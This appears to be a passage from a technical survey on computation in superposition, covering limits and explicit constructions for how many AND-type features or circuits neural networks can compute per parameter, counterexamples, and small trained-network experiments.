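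Even the corrected count is too large for the models it is meant to describe. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 128 billion bits. Distinguishing the rearrangements of a trillion-word text would take a trillion bits even if each word contributed only one. Many rearrangements must therefore produce the same model, which contradicts the assumption that each produces a different one. That assumption could hold only for texts that are short compared with the size of the network.

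There is also little reason to expect the models to differ much. Random rearrangement destroys grammar and meaning but leaves the frequency of each word unchanged, so a model that learned only the general patterns in such a text would learn the same frequencies from every rearrangement. Two models could differ systematically only if they had memorized accidental sequences of words.

Some experiments with shuffled text support the easier part of the suggestion, that a model trained on scrambled text differs from one trained on ordinary text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on natural and shuffled text, then trained them further on specific tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the words of the test sentences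 were shuffled, the model first trained on natural text scored 68.11 after further training on natural examples and 79.96 after further training on shuffled ones.

Their models also included one trained on text that kept only the original word frequencies. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) describes this as reshuffling the entire corpus. Testing the suggestion would require training many such models, each on a different reshuffling, and measuring how often they disagree. If they disagreed often enough, the result would be a limit on how much word order an architecture can memorize. Turning that into a limit on features would require an argument about how many features it takes to memorize a given amount of text.

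## Explicit constructions that come close to the limit

For the pairwise-AND task, Adler and Shavit designed a network that comes close to their lower limit. It computes any list of m′ ANDs with O(√m′ log m′) neurons and O(m′ log² m′) parameters, if at most two input features are active at once. They set all the weights by a fixed recipe, without training.

### One AND through the layers

The network gives every input feature a code, which is a small random set of neurons. If y is the list of the m feature values, the layer's activations are

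x = Cy,

where C is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Each entry is 1 with a probability of about (log m)/n, so a code contains about log m neurons. Averaging the activations over a feature's code gives about 1 if the feature is active. For an inactive feature the average is only of order 1/log m, because two random codes seldom share more than a few neurons. A threshold at one half therefore recovers every feature.

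Suppose the network has to compute a million ANDs, each with two input features of its own. Let each code have 20 neurons and each layer 80,000. For a French text that mentions a dog, the AND of these two features goes through five steps:

1. The 20 neurons in the code for French and the 20 in the code for dog have an activation of 1. Almost all the others are at 0.
2. Averaging over each code gives a reading of 1 for French and 1 for dog. For an inactive feature, such as horse, the reading is usually 0. About one time in a hundred, its code shares a neuron with the active ones and the reading is 1/20.
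3. French-and-dog has its own code of 20 neurons. The weights send the readings for French and dog to all 20, so each neuron receives 2. As in the single-neuron AND, a bias of −1 and a ReLU turn this into 1, or into 0 if only French is active.
4. Averaging over these 20 neurons gives 1, so the AND is true.
5. The weights send this result to a new random code, which represents French-and-dog in the next layer.

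Adler and Shavit call the shared set of neurons in step 3 an output channel, because it belongs to the output rather than to either input. They report that later experiments found output channels in small trained networks too.

Step 2 produces two million readings, far more than the layer has neurons, so the network cannot store them, but it doesn't need to. Steps 2 and 3 are both weighted sums up to the ReLU, so the designer can multiply their two tables of weights together beforehand into a single 80,000-by-80,000 table. The same applies to steps 4 and 5. The ReLU acts only on the 80,000 compressed values.

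The width has to be large enough to keep the noise in step 3 small. In the example, each neuron belongs to the codes of about 250 outputs, so it receives readings from about 500 inputs. About 1 per cent of these readings are 1/20 when they should be 0, which adds about 1/4 to the neuron's total. With only 20,000 neurons, each neuron would receive four times as many readings, and each reading would be four times as likely to be wrong. The noise would then be about 4, which is larger than a signal of 2. In general, the noise grows in proportion to m′ log² m′/n², so it stays small if n is a sufficiently large multiple of √m′ log m′.

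Some noise gets through even in a wide layer, and without correction it would build up from one layer to the next. Adler and Shavit remove it with two more ReLU steps, which compute

y = ReLU(x − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

These turn any value up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and any value from 3/4 up into exactly 1. Each layer therefore starts from error-free inputs, so the designer can chain any number of layers. An unlucky choice of random codes could still make a layer fail, but the designer can test every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if any result is wrong.

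### Inputs that feed many outputs

Output channels work badly for an input that takes part in many ANDs, because the network must send that input to the codes of all the corresponding outputs. An input that feeds 1,000 outputs would reach about 20,000 of the 80,000 neurons. Two such inputs would share about 5,000 neurons by chance, and each of those neurons would behave as though a real AND were true.

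Adler and Shavit define the feature influence of an input as the number of outputs it can change. They call an input light if it feeds at most m′^(1/4) outputs, which is about 32 for a million outputs, and heavy if it feeds more. Two inputs that feed 32 outputs each reach about 640 neurons each and share only about five of them by chance. As influence grows past 32, the number of neurons shared by chance soon exceeds the 20 in a real output channel.

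The design sorts the ANDs by the influence of their inputs and computes each group on separate neurons.

| Inputs to the AND | How the network assigns neurons (for a million outputs) |
|---|---|
| Two light | Each AND has a random code, and both inputs go to it |
| Two heavy | Each input has a random set containing about one neuron in 32, and the AND uses the neurons where the two sets meet |
| One light, one heavy with up to 1,000 outputs | The heavy input has a random set, and the light input goes to about one in 32 of its partner's neurons |
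| One light, one heavy with over 1,000 outputs | The heavy input reaches a fixed fraction of the neurons, and its input code shares no neurons with any other |

For two heavy inputs, the random sets do not depend on which ANDs the network must compute. The all-pairs network in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* also uses random sets of this kind. Using them for light inputs would create too much noise, because there can be so many light inputs. If two million inputs each had such a set, every neuron would receive readings from about 63,000 inputs instead of 500. But a million ANDs take only two million inputs in total, counting repeats, so at most about 63,000 inputs can feed more than 32 outputs each.

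The construction in the last row of the table needs a safeguard, because two of these very influential inputs fill that part of the network with false results when they are active together. A single cutoff neuron, which receives 1 from each of them and has a bias of −1, becomes active only in this case. Its large negative weights then force all the results in that group to 0. If the AND of the two inputs is on the list, the group for two heavy inputs computes it.

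### How close the network comes to the limit

Adler and Shavit prove a bound of O(√m′ log m′) neurons in the main text of their paper. Some copies of the abstract instead print O(√(m′ log m′)), which would equal the lower limit. The main-text bound is correct because squaring it gives the printed parameter count, m′ log² m′, while squaring the abstract's version gives only m′ log m′.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, from the same period, also describes an alternative design that alternates computation with error-correcting layers. Shi and colleagues put its capacity at Õ(n^(3/2)) features in a layer of n neurons when k is fixed. Adler and Shavit's design has a capacity of about n², up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a million features would take 10,000 neurons in the first design and 1,000 in Adler and Shavit's.

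Adler and Shavit also show that the weights need little precision. Most are small integer multiples of a common constant, so the weights take O(1) bits each on average if the network can decode a variable-length code. With fixed-length numbers, they take O(log log m′) bits each.

The agreement with the lower limit is in growth rates, and the actual parameter counts are far apart. The 80,000-neuron layer in the example has 6.4 billion weights, or 6,400 per AND, while the counting argument requires only about 1.16 million 16-bit parameters in total. The 6,400 is the product of a factor of 400 from log² m′ and a factor of 16 from the extra width needed to bring the noise down to a quarter. Even 80,000 neurons may be too few, since some neurons receive several times the average noise.

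A network without superposition can get closer to the limit if zero weights are not counted as parameters. Each AND has its own neuron, with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a million ANDs need three million non-zero parameters. Most of the information is in the positions of the non-zero weights. With 10,000 input features, listing the two inputs of every AND takes about 26.6 million bits, while the minimum from the counting argument is 25.6 million bits for a list in a chosen order.

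Superposition reduces the number of neurons, but it reduces the number of parameters only if every possible connection counts as a parameter. With 10,000 input features, the plain network has ten billion possible connections, nearly all with zero weight. If a designer can omit these, the plain network has fewer parameters than the one in superposition. The constructions therefore support parameter count as an estimate mainly for dense layers, which store every weight, including zeros.

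### Fitting small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel at Apollo Research designed a way to pack whole networks, or circuits, into a larger network, rather than very small computations such as ANDs. Each of the T circuits has w neurons and so about w² weights per layer, while the large network has n neurons per layer. Inactive circuits receive zeros as input.

In the original design, each neuron of a circuit corresponds to about log n neurons of the large network, and the readout averages over them. Many circuits share the same neuron of the large network, so an active circuit can disturb the others. Bushnaq and Mendel based their parameter estimate on this interference within a single layer.

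The calculation counted only the active circuits as sources of noise. After one layer, however, some signal from the active circuits has leaked into the inactive ones, so their readings are no longer exactly zero. Their weights are still present in the large network and pass this noise on. Each layer then multiplies the error by about √(Tw/n). This factor is above 1 when the circuits have more neurons in total (Tw) than the large network has (n), which is exactly when the network uses superposition. The error then grows exponentially with depth.

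The 2025 repair requires that inactive circuits not respond to small inputs, which a negative bias before the ReLU can ensure. Large neurons that belong only to inactive circuits then output zero and block the noise. Noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using, and each circuit uses only a small fraction of the layer. The repair also lets any two circuits share at most one neuron for any given position in the circuits, and it reshuffles the assignments from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't repeatedly interfere with each other.

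The limit on T follows from how often circuits share neurons. The construction splits the large layer into w blocks of n/w neurons, one for each neuron of a circuit. In each block, a circuit uses S neurons and averages over them.

- Two circuits share a neuron in a given block with a probability of about S²w/n. When they do, one adds 1/S of its signal to the other's reading. The mean squared interference is therefore (S²w/n) × (1/S²), or w/n, for a signal of size 1.
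- With k circuits active, an inactive circuit picks up a mean squared error of about kw/n.
- In the next layer, an active circuit receives a share w/n of this error from each of about T inactive circuits. Its mean squared error is then about T × (w/n) × (kw/n), which is kTw²/n².

Each further layer adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Typical errors stay small only if T is well below n²/(kw²).

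For every circuit to work on every input, the design has to allow for the largest error as well. There are roughly T^k combinations of active circuits. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of N errors is about √(2 ln N) times the typical size. With N at about T^k, the largest squared error is about 2k ln T times the typical one. This adds another factor of k and a logarithm, so the limit becomes

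T = Õ(n²/(k²w²)).

For a layer of 10,000 neurons and circuits of width 10, with three active at once, n²/(k²w²) is about 110,000 circuits. Without superposition, the layer has room for only 1,000. Together, the 110,000 circuits have about 11 million weights per layer, while the large layer has 100 million, or about nine for each circuit weight.

This figure leaves out logarithmic factors, and dividing by ln T alone reduces it to about 12,000. The rule about shared neurons is also a serious constraint at this size. The 1,000 neurons in each block form 499,500 pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair. With 110,000 circuits, there are fewer than five pairs for each, so a circuit can use at most three neurons per block. An inactive circuit that shared one neuron with each of the three active ones would then have a reading as strong as a real signal. To keep this error to a quarter of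 the signal, each circuit needs 12 neurons per block, and at most about 7,600 circuits fit.

### A test with hand-set weights

In December 2025, researchers tested the repaired design by setting a network's weights by hand. Their large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4. Only 250 would fit without superposition. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in every layer, only if an on-off indicator was set to 1. It also had to pass the indicator to the next layer.

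The researchers added the indicator because a plain rotation does not suppress small inputs, so a slight disturbance to an inactive circuit would come out rotated but just as large. They also had to change how the weights were combined, because the original rule assumed that different circuits had unrelated weights, and these circuits shared many of theirs.

They measured the distance between the correct arrow and the network's answer. An error of 1, the length of the arrow, is no better than always guessing the average. By this standard, the average circuit did better than guessing for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. The worst circuits failed much sooner:

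| Active circuits | Rotations for which all 557 circuits did better than guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The error calculations were accurate while the noise was small, but they underestimated the errors in later layers. Once the noise was strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons let more noise through, which switched on still more neurons. The errors then grew faster than linearly with depth.

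For one active circuit, the formula gives n²/w² = 62,500 before logarithmic factors, and the test reached less than 1 per cent of that. The large network had about 112 weights per layer for each circuit weight. Parameter count was therefore a poor numerical estimate here, although the network was small and its design was general. A network built specifically for rotations could do better.

Extra layers would reduce the noise in the indicators by rounding each one to 0 or 1, which is how Adler and Shavit's network keeps errors from building up. An arrow can point in any direction, so there is no correct value to round it to unless the designer allows only certain angles. Error correction is therefore much easier for true-or-false features than for continuous quantities.

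Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, uses a different arrangement, which divides each layer into blocks of memory and eliminates the errors when only one circuit is active. This construction does not extend directly to several active circuits, because they would have to use the memory at the same time.

### Pairs of features in an attention head

Transformers also use attention heads to compute with pairs of features at different positions in a text. A head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and copies information mainly from the positions with the highest scores. For example, it might have to give a high score to an opening bracket when the current symbol is a closing bracket.

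The head calculates the score by mapping the n activations at the current position to a list of h numbers, mapping those at the earlier position to another list of h numbers, and taking the inner product of the two lists. Each map has nh weights. If the head handled each pair of features separately, it could check only about h unrelated pairs.

Superposition allows an attention head to detect many more pairs of features. Suppose f is the direction for closing brackets and g the direction for opening brackets. For activations x at the current position and z at the earlier one, the product (x·f)(z·g) is about 1 if both features are present. Summing these products over B pairs of features gives a score of about the number of pairs present. To fit the sum into the head, the designer projects one side onto h random dimensions and rescales it.

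Each absent pair adds noise to the score. A random overlap is about 1/√n on one side and about 1/√h on the side that has passed through the projection, so each absent pair contributes about 1/√(nh). B such terms with random signs add up to about √(B/(nh)). The noise stays below the signal as long as B is less than about nh, up to logarithmic factors, and no single feature appears in more than about h pairs. With 4,096 activations and an h of 128, the limit is about 524,000 pairs for 1.05 million weights. That is about one pair for every two parameters, and some 4,000 times as many pairs as the head could check separately.

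This calculation is only heuristic, but Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proves a similar result. The task there involves m items, such as words, and a list of m′ relations between them. For any selection of the items, the attention layer must find which of them are related. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension, which is h multiplied by the number of heads. The layer needs a total key dimension of at least

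Ω((m′/n) log(m²/m′)),

and an explicit construction achieves

O((m′/n + Δ) log m′),

where Δ is the largest number of relations that any one item has. Multiplying by n converts these into numbers of weights. If no item has far more relations than the average, both are proportional to m′, up to logarithmic factors.

The construction uses many small heads and takes the highest score among them. This prevents relations in different heads from adding to each other's noise, as they would in a single large head. In Adler's experiments with one-layer models, performance improved abruptly once the total key dimension reached about m′ log m/n. The theorem covers only one layer, so it does not account for errors that build up over several layers.

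### The cost of having more features active

Adler and Shavit's basic design fails if three inputs are active. For example, if two of them are very influential, they trigger the cutoff neuron, which also suppresses a true AND between one of them and the third.

The solution is to run many copies of the network in parallel, arranged in pairs. For each input feature, a coin toss decides which copy in each pair receives it. If k features are active, the probability that two particular ones land in the same copy of a given pair, without any of the others, is 1/2^(k−1). That copy then computes their AND correctly. Any copy that receives more than two active features sets its outputs to 0, and the network combines the results from all the copies. To ensure that any two features in any possible set of k active features have at least one copy to themselves, the network needs O(k·2ᵏ·log m) copies,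 which increases its width by the same factor.

In the circuits design, having more circuits active reduces the number that fit by a factor of k². The following figures omit unknown constants and use two million input features, as in the earlier example.

| Active features or circuits (k) | Factor by which the AND network's width grows (k·2ᵏ·log₂ m) | Factor by which the number of circuits falls (k²) |
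|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 9 |
| 5 | 3,300 | 25 |
| 10 | 210,000 | 100 |

With three active features, the layer of 80,000 neurons would grow to about 40 million. A network with a separate neuron for every AND would need only a million and would work however many features were active. Superposition saves neurons with larger k only if the number of outputs is enormous. Adler and Shavit's extension works only while k is at most of order log m′.

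The exponential overhead probably comes from the copying method rather than the task. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers a single threshold unit that computes one decision from stored features, where the interference grows only as √(k/n), as it does when reading a single feature. For an AND, the unit can add the readings of the two features and place its threshold at 3/2. This does not show how to avoid the exponential overhead, because a network must make many decisions at once and store the results for the next layer. But the lower limit, which was proved with only two active features, does not show that the overhead is necessary.

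The attention construction has a limitation similar to that of the circuits. If k features are active at each of the two positions, they form k² combinations, and each combination adds noise. The total noise is about √(k²B/(nh)), so the number of pairs a head can check falls to about nh/k².

The factor of k² can determine whether superposition helps at all. The circuits design holds about n²/(k²w²) circuits, whereas a layer that gives each circuit its own neurons holds n/w, so superposition is better only if n is greater than k²w. For circuits of width 10, a layer of 10,000 neurons benefits from superposition with up to about 31 active circuits, and logarithmic factors lower that limit further. With 64 active circuits, the layer would need more than 40,000 neurons to benefit.

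The number of circuits therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters only if k stays fixed as the network gets wider. If k grew in proportion to √n, the formula would give a number of circuits proportional to n, and the neuron count would be the better guide.

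## Counterexamples: more computed features than parameters

The lower limit proved by Adler and Shavit depends on how many different functions an architecture must be able to compute, so it does not apply to a layer that always computes the same features. Such a layer can compute far more features than it has parameters. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a layer from which one can read the AND of every pair of input features. A million input features form about 500 billion pairs, and if at most two of the features are active at once, about 6 billion parameters are enough to compute the AND of every pair.

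### A layer that computes every pairwise AND

Each neuron in this layer receives a random selection of the input features, with a weight of 1 on each, and has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, its activation is one less than the number of its features that are active, or 0 if none are. One reads the AND of French and dog by averaging the activations of the neurons that receive both features.

If the text is in French and mentions a dog, each neuron that receives both of these features has an activation of at least 1, so the average over these neurons is at least 1. If the text is in French and mentions football but no dog, each of these neurons is active only if it also receives the football feature. The average is then the share of these neurons that receive football, which is small if each neuron receives only a small part of the features.

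In the paper's construction, each of the m features connects to each of the n neurons with probability log² m/√n. Any two features then share about log⁴ m neurons, which is enough to average out chance variation, and a third feature connects to only a small fraction of those. For a fixed number of active features, O(log⁸ m/ε²) neurons are enough to compute every AND to within ε. Each neuron has m weights, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to m, up to logarithmic factors, while the number of ANDs grows as m².

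Changing the bias to −2 and adjusting the connections gives a layer for three-way ANDs. A million features have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of these. Any true-or-false function of a few features is a weighted sum of such ANDs, so a suitable readout can recover it too.

At realistic sizes, log⁸ m is enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million input features it is about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms. A layer with that many neurons would have about 50,000 times as many parameters as there are ANDs. If the unknown constant and ε are both 1, the ANDs outnumber the parameters only above about 30 trillion input features.

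The eighth power comes from a choice made for convenience in the proof, though, and a different choice needs far fewer neurons. Suppose each feature goes to a quarter of the neurons, and a reading of one half or more counts as true. With French and football active, the reading for French and dog is wrong only if football reaches at least half of the neurons that French and dog share. For any given trio of features, the chance of this is at most about e^(−0.0084n), or 1.5 × 10⁻²² for 6,000 neurons. A million features form about 10¹⁸ such trios, counting the different roles each feature can play, so a random layer of 6,000 neurons almost certainly gets every AND right on every input. The layer has 6 billion weights, all 0 or 1, and computes about 83 ANDs per parameter.

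The number of neurons needed rises quickly with the number of active features. The same calculation gives about 32,000 neurons for three active features, or 16 ANDs per parameter. For seven, it gives about 600,000 neurons, and the network has more parameters than ANDs.

### Inputs in superposition

So far, each input feature has been given as a separate number. A layer in the middle of a network would instead receive the m features in superposition, as n activations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives the width for this case as Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons in its abstract, but as Õ(√m/ε²) in the theorem in the main text and a corollary in the appendix. Without the logarithmic factors, a million input features would need 10,000 neurons according to the abstract and 1,000 according to the theorem.

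The abstract's figure fits the layer with random connections. Each neuron adds up readings of about m/√n features, and each reading has an error of about 1/√n. If the errors have random signs, their sum is about √m/n^(3/4), which is small only if n is well above m^(2/3). The proof sketch for the theorem leaves out the error calculation that would reduce this width. But proving the theorem takes only one suitable layer, and the paper's result about random weights provides one.

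The exponent 2/3 also appears in another of the paper's results, on networks of many layers that correct their errors as they go, and Adler and Shavit quote it for that case. For a single layer, the ANDs, of which there are about m²/2, outnumber the parameters at either width. A square layer has about m^(4/3) parameters at the larger width and about m at the smaller one, up to logarithmic factors.

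### Random networks already do it

The paper proves that even a layer with no biases and with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution almost certainly makes every pairwise AND readable to within ε if it has Ω̃(1/ε²) neurons.

The readout for French and dog adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the text mentions a dog but is not in French, the weights for French have no effect on the activations. Whether a neuron's activation is added or subtracted is then random, so the total is close to zero.

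When both features are active, a neuron's two weights reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs. If no other features are active, the neurons with matching signs have an average activation of 0.80, in units of the weights' standard deviation, and the others average 0.33. The readout only has to rescale this difference to 1.

Random weights also work for inputs in superposition, with any number of features up to a fixed power of n. The proof requires the activation vector to have nearly the same length on every input, and two extra layers can ensure this.

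*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* connects this result with Marks's 2024 observation that the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts can be read from the activations of language models. The XOR is true if exactly one of the two concepts is present. It equals the sum of the two features minus twice their AND, so it can be read wherever the features and their AND can, even if the model has learned nothing about that pair.

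Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an early version of the all-pairs network "outperforms our lower bound". They set it aside because its inputs and outputs are not in superposition and because its errors limit it to one layer. But their bound holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition, so this difference cannot explain why the network outperforms it. The network does so because it computes every pair. There is only one set of all pairs, so specifying it takes no bits. If the outputs had to come in a chosen order, the readouts would have to encode that order.

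### Reading every AND from one stored code

A threshold unit can also read an AND from stored features without a hidden layer in between. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate how many dimensions this takes. They give each of the m features a random direction and add the directions of the k active ones. Each AND has its own threshold unit, which adds the readings of its two features. Without interference, the total would be 2 if both features were active, 1 if only one was, and 0 if neither was, so the threshold must be between 1 and 2.

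Suppose 20 of a million features are active. The noise in one reading then has a typical size of σ = √(20/n). The largest upward error is about 2.45σ among the 20 active features and about 5.26σ among the inactive ones. In the worst case, a pair contains the feature with the largest error from each group, so its readings sum to about 1 + 7.70σ instead of 1. With a threshold of 3/2, the layer computes every AND correctly if 7.70σ is less than 1/2, which requires about 4,750 dimensions.

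A higher threshold works better because true ANDs are much rarer than false ones, so their largest errors are smaller. The lowest total for a true AND is about 2 − 4.90σ. A threshold can separate true ANDs from false ones if 7.70σ + 4.90σ is less than 1, which takes about 3,180 dimensions. The best threshold is then about 1.61.

| Requirement | Dimensions, threshold of 3/2 | Dimensions, best threshold |
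|---|---|---|
| Every AND is right on almost every input | 4,750 | 3,180 |
| The expected number of wrong ANDs is close to zero | 5,380 | 3,430 |

The expected number of errors is harder to keep low because errors come in clusters. If the reading of one active feature is unusually high, its ANDs with many inactive features can all be wrong at once. Such inputs may be very rare and still add many errors to the average. The paper's title refers to the shape of the largest errors, which fill only a box because the pairs share readings. If every pair had its own independent noise, they would fill a ball that contains this box.

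These formulas are first-order approximations for large k. They give roughly the width at which the layer goes from failing to succeeding, and a reliable layer needs to be somewhat wider. In simulations with 1,024 active features out of about 1.1 trillion and a near-optimal threshold, the layer computed every AND correctly in about 15 per cent of trials at the estimated centre of this transition. At 1.35 times that width, it succeeded in 97 per cent. For the layer to work on every possible set of active features, the width has to grow as k² log m instead of k log m.

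With 3,180 dimensions, the threshold units for all 500 billion ANDs have about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ weights, or 3,180 for each AND. If all of these count as parameters, this is no longer a counterexample. But the weights for each AND are the sum of its two features' directions, so the million directions and one shared threshold determine every unit. The directions consist of 3.2 billion numbers, or one for every 157 ANDs. Since the directions are random, a short program with a fixed seed could generate suitable ones, so even these numbers would not have to be stored.

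Li and colleagues also describe a code that needs only 2k numbers, because it stores the coefficients of a polynomial instead of adding up directions. The features are numbered from 1 to m, and the polynomial q(y) is the product of (y − l)² over the active features l. Then q(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not, so q(i) + q(j) is below one half only when both i and j are active. One threshold unit can compute this sum, which is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant. With 20 active features, 40 coefficients are enough for all 500 billion ANDs, but the largest coefficient can be about 240 digits long.

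### Features packed into precise weights

In the all-pairs examples, one simple rule determines which features the network computes. A network can also compute more features than it has parameters without such a rule, if its weights are extremely precise. For example, the memorization network designed by Vardi and colleagues packs many labels into a single weight.

The network works in three stages:

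1. It maps every input to a point on a line, with all the points at least 2 apart.
2. It divides the line into about √N intervals and selects two long whole numbers for the interval that contains the current input. One encodes the positions of all the stored points in that interval, and the other encodes their labels.
3. It extracts the positions one at a time and compares each with the input. When it finds a match, it outputs the corresponding label.

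Ignoring logarithmic factors, a trillion true-or-false labels divide into about a million intervals of a million labels each. About a million parameters therefore store all the labels, and any label could have been different without affecting the rest. However, each parameter needs about a million bits, so the total is still about a trillion bits.

Vardi and colleagues use VC dimension, the classical measure of a network's capacity, to show that the number of parameters cannot go much lower. The VC dimension is the largest N for which some set of N inputs can receive all 2^N combinations of true-or-false labels as the parameters vary. P parameters of b bits each have only 2^(Pb) settings, so the VC dimension is at most Pb. For ReLU networks, it is also at most of order P², however precise the weights are. Memorizing N labels therefore takes at least about √N parameters, and weights longer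 than about √N bits do not reduce the number needed any further.

The saving also depends on depth, because extracting the digits takes many layers. Vardi and colleagues show that a network with L layers needs about N/L parameters to store N arbitrary labels, up to logarithmic factors, even if its weights have unlimited precision. By that estimate, a network with 100 layers can store only about 100 arbitrary labels per parameter. For networks with few layers, the number of parameters therefore limits how many arbitrary labels they can store nearly as tightly as the number of bits does.

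This limit can fail with other activation functions. A network that labels x by whether sin(θx) is positive has one parameter, θ, but for any n, there are n inputs that it can label in every possible combination. Its VC dimension is infinite because θ is a real number and can encode unlimited data.

A limit stated in bits rules out all these counterexamples that rely on high-precision parameters, but not the all-pairs layer, whose 6 billion weights take only one bit each.

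### Which features count as different

The all-pairs layer is compatible with a limit only if most of its 500 billion ANDs do not count as separate features. One reason not to count them is that nobody chose them independently, since the million input features determine every AND. The results are so closely tied together that, as Li and colleagues show, five readings are enough to check that all 500 billion are right on a given input: the two highest among the inactive features, and the highest and two lowest among the active ones.

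Features are independently chosen if other parameter settings would let the network compute any one of them without the others. This differs from statistical independence, which concerns how often features are active together. If the parameters can be set to include or leave out each of M features separately, then M is at most Pb, by the counting argument behind Adler and Shavit's lower limit.

This reply preserves the limit but makes features harder to count in a trained model. Suppose a model detects every combination of 1,000 topics and 100 languages. If it learned each combination separately, it has 100,000 independently chosen features. If it produces them all with one rule, it has about 1,100 features and the rule. The list of combinations it detects would be the same in both cases.

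One could also count only the features that later layers use. This would exclude most of the ANDs in a random layer, which can be read from the activations although no later layer uses them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* warns that reading a concept from a model's activations, even with 80 per cent of the variance explained, may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept. The warning also covers features that sparse autoencoders find. Shi and colleagues likewise require evidence about the model's later behaviour before they accept that the model relies on a readable feature.

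Requiring the network to use every AND does not by itself restore the limit. A single neuron that receives all one million features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1 is active exactly when at least one of the 500 billion ANDs is true. Its activation therefore depends on all of them, but it has only 1,000,001 parameters. Requiring each AND to have its own separately chosen effect on the output would restore the limit, but only because specifying those choices would take so many bits.

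The known networks of arbitrary depth suggest that using features repeatedly takes more parameters per feature than making them readable once. The error-correcting design in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* handles Õ(n^(3/2)) features in a layer with about n² parameters. The paper also estimates, without proof, that a network can store and compute with about n² features, up to logarithmic factors. That estimate is close to Adler and Shavit's figure, although the paper that makes it also contains the all-pairs counterexample.

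The count also depends on how accurate a feature has to be. With 20 active features, a network that always outputs "false" gets only about 190 of the 500 billion ANDs wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the average share of wrong ANDs in their layer approaches zero whenever n/k grows without limit, regardless of the number of features. Average accuracy is too weak a standard for deciding which ANDs a network computes.

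One objection in online discussion is that the claim depends heavily on what "different" means. If every possible state of a layer counted as a feature, a layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each would have 2^65,536 features. A tentative alternative is that explaining why a model performs well never takes more bits than the model contains, which limits the length of the explanation instead of the number of features. The all-pairs layer fits this version easily, because a few sentences explain all 500 billion ANDs. But a model's performance also depends on its inputs, which can be arbitrarily complex, and it is unclear how much of that complexity the explanation would have to include.

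These counterexamples are consistent with a limit of Pb bits on independently chosen computation, where P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits per parameter. The resulting limit on the number of features depends on how many bits it takes to specify each additional feature once the others are known. With 16-bit parameters, the limit is 0.8 features per parameter if each feature takes 20 bits, and 16 if each takes one bit. A feature that a rule already determines takes no additional bits, so the bit limit doesn't restrict the number of such features.

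## Experiments on small trained networks

The constructions use weights set by hand, but in practice training sets the weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on examples. It is not guaranteed to produce a network like Adler and Shavit's. In experiments on small networks, training often makes features share neurons, but the number of features it fits into a network of a given size depends on the task and the loss.

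### Codes in the signs of the weights

In Adler and Shavit's design, both inputs to an AND go to the same set of neurons, called the output channel. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for such sets in trained networks. The first network had 16 inputs, one layer of 16 neurons and a single output, which had to be true if any of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to one AND.

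They sorted the neurons by the sign of their weight to the output. In neurons with a positive output weight, which push the answer towards true, the two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights. For example, both inputs of one pair had positive weights to the same six neurons, which form the code for that pair's AND. Neurons with a negative output weight tended to have weights of opposite sign on the two inputs of a pair, so they responded when only one of the two was active. These neurons helped cancel the false signals that arise where codes overlap.

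The researchers reconstructed the formula from the weights alone. They ignored the signs and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. This method recovered almost every pair when the network had been trained on enough examples. They also trained a network of 128 neurons to detect four consecutive ones in a string of 128 digits. Codes read from its weights gave exactly the right set of positions for 83 per cent of test strings, although the training examples had only indicated whether a run was present.

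The first network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so each AND could have had its own neuron, yet the codes overlapped. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to end at an overlapping solution because there are far more of them. Shared neurons are therefore not evidence that a network is computing as many features as it can.

### Adding features at a fixed size

To find out when a network reaches its capacity, Adler and colleagues trained layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons on formulas made of 2 to 64 randomly chosen four-input ANDs, with 32 inputs in total. They averaged the results over ten formulas of each length. In the examples where the answer was false, three of the four inputs to some AND were active, so the network had to learn the ANDs precisely.

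At all three sizes, errors began to build up once there were about as many ANDs as neurons. A plain network with one neuron per AND could have handled as many. The researchers acknowledge that their networks did not really achieve superposition.

They explain the limit by counting positive weights. A neuron belongs to the code for an AND if its output weight and its weights from all four inputs are positive. Errors appeared once the average AND had fewer than about two such neurons. About half of the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the input weights on those neurons were positive. With n neurons and m inputs, that leaves nm/4 positive weights. Each code neuron uses four of them, so m′ ANDs can have about

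nm/(16m′)

code neurons each. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, this gives two, which matches the trained networks. For 64 ANDs it gives one, and the networks had slightly more.

If each AND needs two code neurons, the formula allows nm/32 ANDs. This would support parameter count as the estimator, because nm is the number of input weights. Here nm/32 equals the number of neurons only because every network had 32 inputs. With 128 inputs, the formula would allow four ANDs per neuron, but the experiments did not test this.

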